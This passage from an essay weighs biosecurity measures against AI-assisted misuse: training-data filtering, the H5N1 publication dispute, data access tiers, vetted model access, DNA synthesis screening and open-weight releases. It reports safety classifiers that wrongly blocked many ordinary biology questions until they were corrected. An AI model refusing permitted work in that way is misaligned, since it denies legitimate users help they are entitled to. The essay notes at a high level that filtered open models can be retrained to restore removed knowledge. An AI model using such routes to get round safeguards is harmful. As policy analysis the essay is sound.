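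Few people would remove this text, because far more people need the warning than would misuse it. With pathogens, the two uses are easier to separate. A doctor needs to know the symptoms of a rare infection and how to treat it, but not how to grow the organism. Still, one paper may contain both kinds of information, and filters make mistakes. The model that called bone cysts a type of bacteria had lost medical knowledge that many patients might want.

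Warnings are usually easier to act on than instructions. Filtering text to keep instructions from a few people, most of whom could not have followed them, can therefore deprive many others of warnings they could have used.

### Information hazards and the flu papers

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. One form, the data hazard, comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Another, the idea hazard, comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. A third, the attention hazard, comes from pointing out a danger that is already public, because a malicious person may not have known which of many published facts mattered.

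Filtering mainly addresses data hazards. It is much less effective against an idea that can be stated in a sentence, and trying to restrict information can itself create an attention hazard. A public list of the most dangerous kinds of data, for example, shows people where to look. Bostrom's categories help describe such risks, but they don't determine when a risk outweighs the benefit of knowing something.

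A dispute over H5N1 bird flu research shows how hard that judgement can be. By 2011 the virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, based mainly in Wisconsin, separately made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

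In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods or the details of the mutations, which could serve as instructions. Supporters of full publication replied that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the same details to know which mutations to look for.

The board had wanted approved scientists to see the complete papers, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. In March the board considered new evidence about the benefits for monitoring, along with revised papers that made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes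 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The case gives some support to both sides. The board changed its mind within months, which suggests that its first judgement rested on incomplete information. But it made both judgements after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference, so it had little chance of keeping the main idea secret.

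Reviewing an experiment's plan before the work starts makes it easier to limit what people learn from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes a 2024 US policy that would have combined reviews of dual-use research and research on enhanced pathogens. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it. A new policy followed in 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for reporting high-risk work.

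### Restricting a paper and restricting a model

When a developer removes a published method from a model's training text, scientists and anyone who wants to misuse the method can still read the paper and put it in the model's context. If a journal withholds the method instead, nobody outside the original group can read it. Filtering therefore hinders research less than censorship would, but it also prevents less misuse.

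Experts can get around a filter more easily than the public can. A virologist knows which papers her model lacks and can supply them. If she has the model's parameters, she may also be able to retrain it cheaply, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models. The cook with the burning pan can't make up for the gap because she doesn't know it exists. A filtered model may give her a fluent wrong answer, whereas she could see that a redacted paper was missing its method.

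The two kinds of restriction also differ in who decides. The flu board discussed two papers for months, heard from the scientists who wrote them and made its recommendations public. A developer filters far more documents, using criteria that it chooses and usually doesn't publish. An author whose work the filter wrongly flags will probably never find out, and so can't object.

Developers are well placed to run a filter because they know their own systems and costs, but they are less able to judge how much a hospital or a public health agency loses from it. Outside specialists could review the definition of the topic and a sample of the removed documents without seeing the whole collection. This would be slower than leaving the decision to the company, but much faster than reviewing each document the way the flu board did.

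### Rules for data and for access to models

The European Union has come closest to writing data filtering into official guidance. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of how a developer might reduce severe risks. Other examples are monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users. The code's example of data to filter is material that could give a model undesirable tendencies, not text about weapons.

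The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but signing the code is voluntary, and developers can meet this requirement in other ways. European law therefore doesn't require anyone to remove dangerous biology from training text.

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose controlling access to risky data before it reaches any developer. They focus on new data about viruses, especially measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. They note that scientists already accept tiered access to sensitive medical records. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent misuse of increasingly capable biological AI.

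*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each type could add to a model's dangerous abilities, and proposes stricter technical controls at higher levels. The paper argues that data may be one of the best places to intervene because computing power and programming skill are now widely available.

For data that doesn't exist yet, this proposal is more promising than filtering, because a laboratory can decide who gets new measurements before anyone has copied them. Filtering out a paper that is already published leaves it available elsewhere on the internet. The proposal does little about the large amount of virology that is already public, and nobody is yet required to follow it.

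The main objection is that such controls could slow useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, examines what would have happened if they had been in force in early 2020. In an outbreak, vaccine researchers most need the newest measurements of how a virus spreads and evades immunity, which are the kind of data the framework would restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues do consider outbreaks, but an emergency exemption would have to work within days, and the flu board had no way of approving readers even after months.

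Scientists who accept some controls still worry about their scope. According to the summary of their *Nature* article in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey want policies on dual-use research to account for AI, but also to acknowledge the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses.

Developers can also restrict who uses a capable model, rather than what it learns. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, proposes basing access to a tool on its level of risk. It gives guidance on what makes a user legitimate and how to verify this. A developer that knows who its users are can also watch for misuse.

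Companies have begun to do this voluntarily. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April 2026. In May it started a programme that sponsors vetted developers of pandemic preparedness tools and extends access to government partners.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safety classifiers were too broad and blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut these false blocks by about 85%, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists more access. Anthropic could measure the mistakes and correct most of them within months because users noticed them. Mistakes in a training filter are harder to notice, and correcting them requires more training.

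Trusted access could still leave out people with good reasons to ask. A researcher at a large university can prove who she is more easily than an independent scientist or a doctor in a country where the company has no staff. Vetting also offers limited protection against a trained insider, who may pass every check.

### Expertise and materials

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments should concentrate on what has held weapons programmes back. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recommends making it harder for these programmes to acquire expertise and to combine the stages of their work.

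Export controls can slow a covert programme even when it gets around them. A group that can't buy a complete set of equipment from one supplier has to collect pieces that may not work well together. Its staff then need further experiments to make them work, which takes time and exposes gaps in their knowledge. She wants more help for countries with weak or no export controls.

She also wants members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on inspections, which the treaty lacks. In her view, inspections can be useful even when they catch no one. The threat of discovery has led programmes to stop work, move equipment, and sometimes destroy documents and stocks. Biological agents are sensitive to their surroundings, so these interruptions can be especially damaging to a weapons programme.

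She opposes regulating new technology as a first response. She would rather have the National Academies of Sciences or the National Institutes of Health observe what scientists can do with AI and where they get stuck, and base any rules on that evidence. Waiting for evidence seems sensible for measures that governments can introduce later, but the case for it is weaker when a decision is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters. Her measures also work better against organised programmes with suppliers and premises than against a skilled person working alone.

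Governments can also control materials. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA, and suppliers can check the sequence and the customer before they make it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this practice to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which prompted private companies to start developing safeguards. In 2024 the US government required recipients of its life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

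On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
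- New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027. It is the most clearly binding of the new measures, but it binds only people and organisations that take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. A later administration could also revise the policy.

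Biosecurity experts gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified support. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but he thought parts of it were vague and wanted suppliers to screen every customer. He also expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that dangerous work need not begin with synthetic DNA and that the rules don't cover older machines.

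Many suppliers want a screening law that covers all of them. Jason Gammack, who runs one of these companies, complains that firms that skip screening can take business away from those that reject suspicious customers. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he adds that screening must also improve, because most systems look for similarity to known threats and AI can design sequences unlike anything in nature. Researchers, former officials and technologists argued for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own products such a law would mostly not affect. Bills are before both chambers of Congress.

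Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a US law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without waiting for a treaty, so that they keep their access to the American market.

### Preparing for prevention to fail

The United Kingdom is funding biological defences that would help even if every restriction failed. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work would also be useful in a natural outbreak, so the money would not be wasted if nobody ever misused a model.

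OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, on top of the government's £100 million. Anthropic has committed up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Most of the companies' share is the use of their own products rather than cash, so its value depends partly on what they charge. The lab will not decide what models may learn, and it would be a poor choice to do so because it will depend on two of the developers whose models could create the risk.

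The lab also has an interest in models that know a great deal about dangerous pathogens. A model that had never read about them would probably be less useful for designing treatments. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the knowledge in a version for vetted users, even if they remove it from the public one.

### What each option assumes

The measures make different assumptions about what a person who wants to cause harm would find hardest to get.

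| Measure | What it assumes is scarce | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a public model's training text | Written knowledge, or help in using it | No |
| Tiered access to new pathogen data | Data that is not yet public | No, it is a proposal |
| Trusted access to capable models | Expert advice | No, companies set the terms |
| Export controls and inspections | Expertise and compatible equipment | National export controls are, but the treaty has no inspections |
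| US rules on synthetic DNA | Materials | Yes, for recipients of federal life-science funding |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Nothing, since it prepares for an outbreak | No, it is a funded project |

Suppose a dangerous project needs adequate instructions, enough skill to follow them and the right materials. In this invented example, someone has an 80% chance of getting the instructions, a 10% chance of having the skill and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If these are independent, the chance of having all three is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4%.

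If a filter lowers the first figure from 80% to 60%, the total falls to 3%. If DNA screening halves the chance of getting materials, the total falls to 2%. Filtering has less effect here because the instructions are available in many other places.

But if an unfiltered model can also correct a beginner's mistakes, and this raises the chance of having enough skill from 10% to 20%, the total rises to 8%. A filter that removes this help brings the total back to 4%, even if the instructions stay just as easy to find. The case for filtering therefore depends mostly on how much a model adds to documents that people can already read. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices found no large effect, but newer models give better advice.

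The real obstacles, skill and access to materials, are related. A trained virologist is more likely than a beginner to have both the skill and an institution that makes her orders look legitimate. Checks on materials may therefore stop many beginners, who would probably have failed anyway, but fewer of the people who could succeed. Hindustan Times reports that RAND recommends combining access restrictions, materials screening, misuse detection, and response plans, because no single safeguard can be enough.

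### Open-weight models

Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't vet users, close their accounts or recall copies if testers later find a dangerous ability. Its main choices come before release: what to train the model on, how to alter it and whether to publish it.

Open-weight models are also useful for research. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a company, and scientists can study its internal workings or adapt it to a neglected disease. *Deep Ignorance* depended on researchers having full control of the models they trained. A ban on release would take these benefits away, while filtering one subject out of the training data would keep most of them.

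The case for filtering is therefore strongest for open-weight models, although filtering is also easiest to undo in them because anyone can retrain them. A developer could publish a filtered model and let vetted researchers use a less filtered version on the developer's own computers. But if a competitor publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, people who want the missing knowledge will download that one. Controls on new data have the advantage that they would also affect developers who have no interest in filtering.

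Publishing a model's parameters cannot be undone, whereas a government can amend a rule on DNA and a company can loosen a classifier that blocks too many questions. If outside experts have time to review only one of a developer's decisions, they should probably review the decision to release the parameters of a highly capable model, along with what it learned from biology texts.
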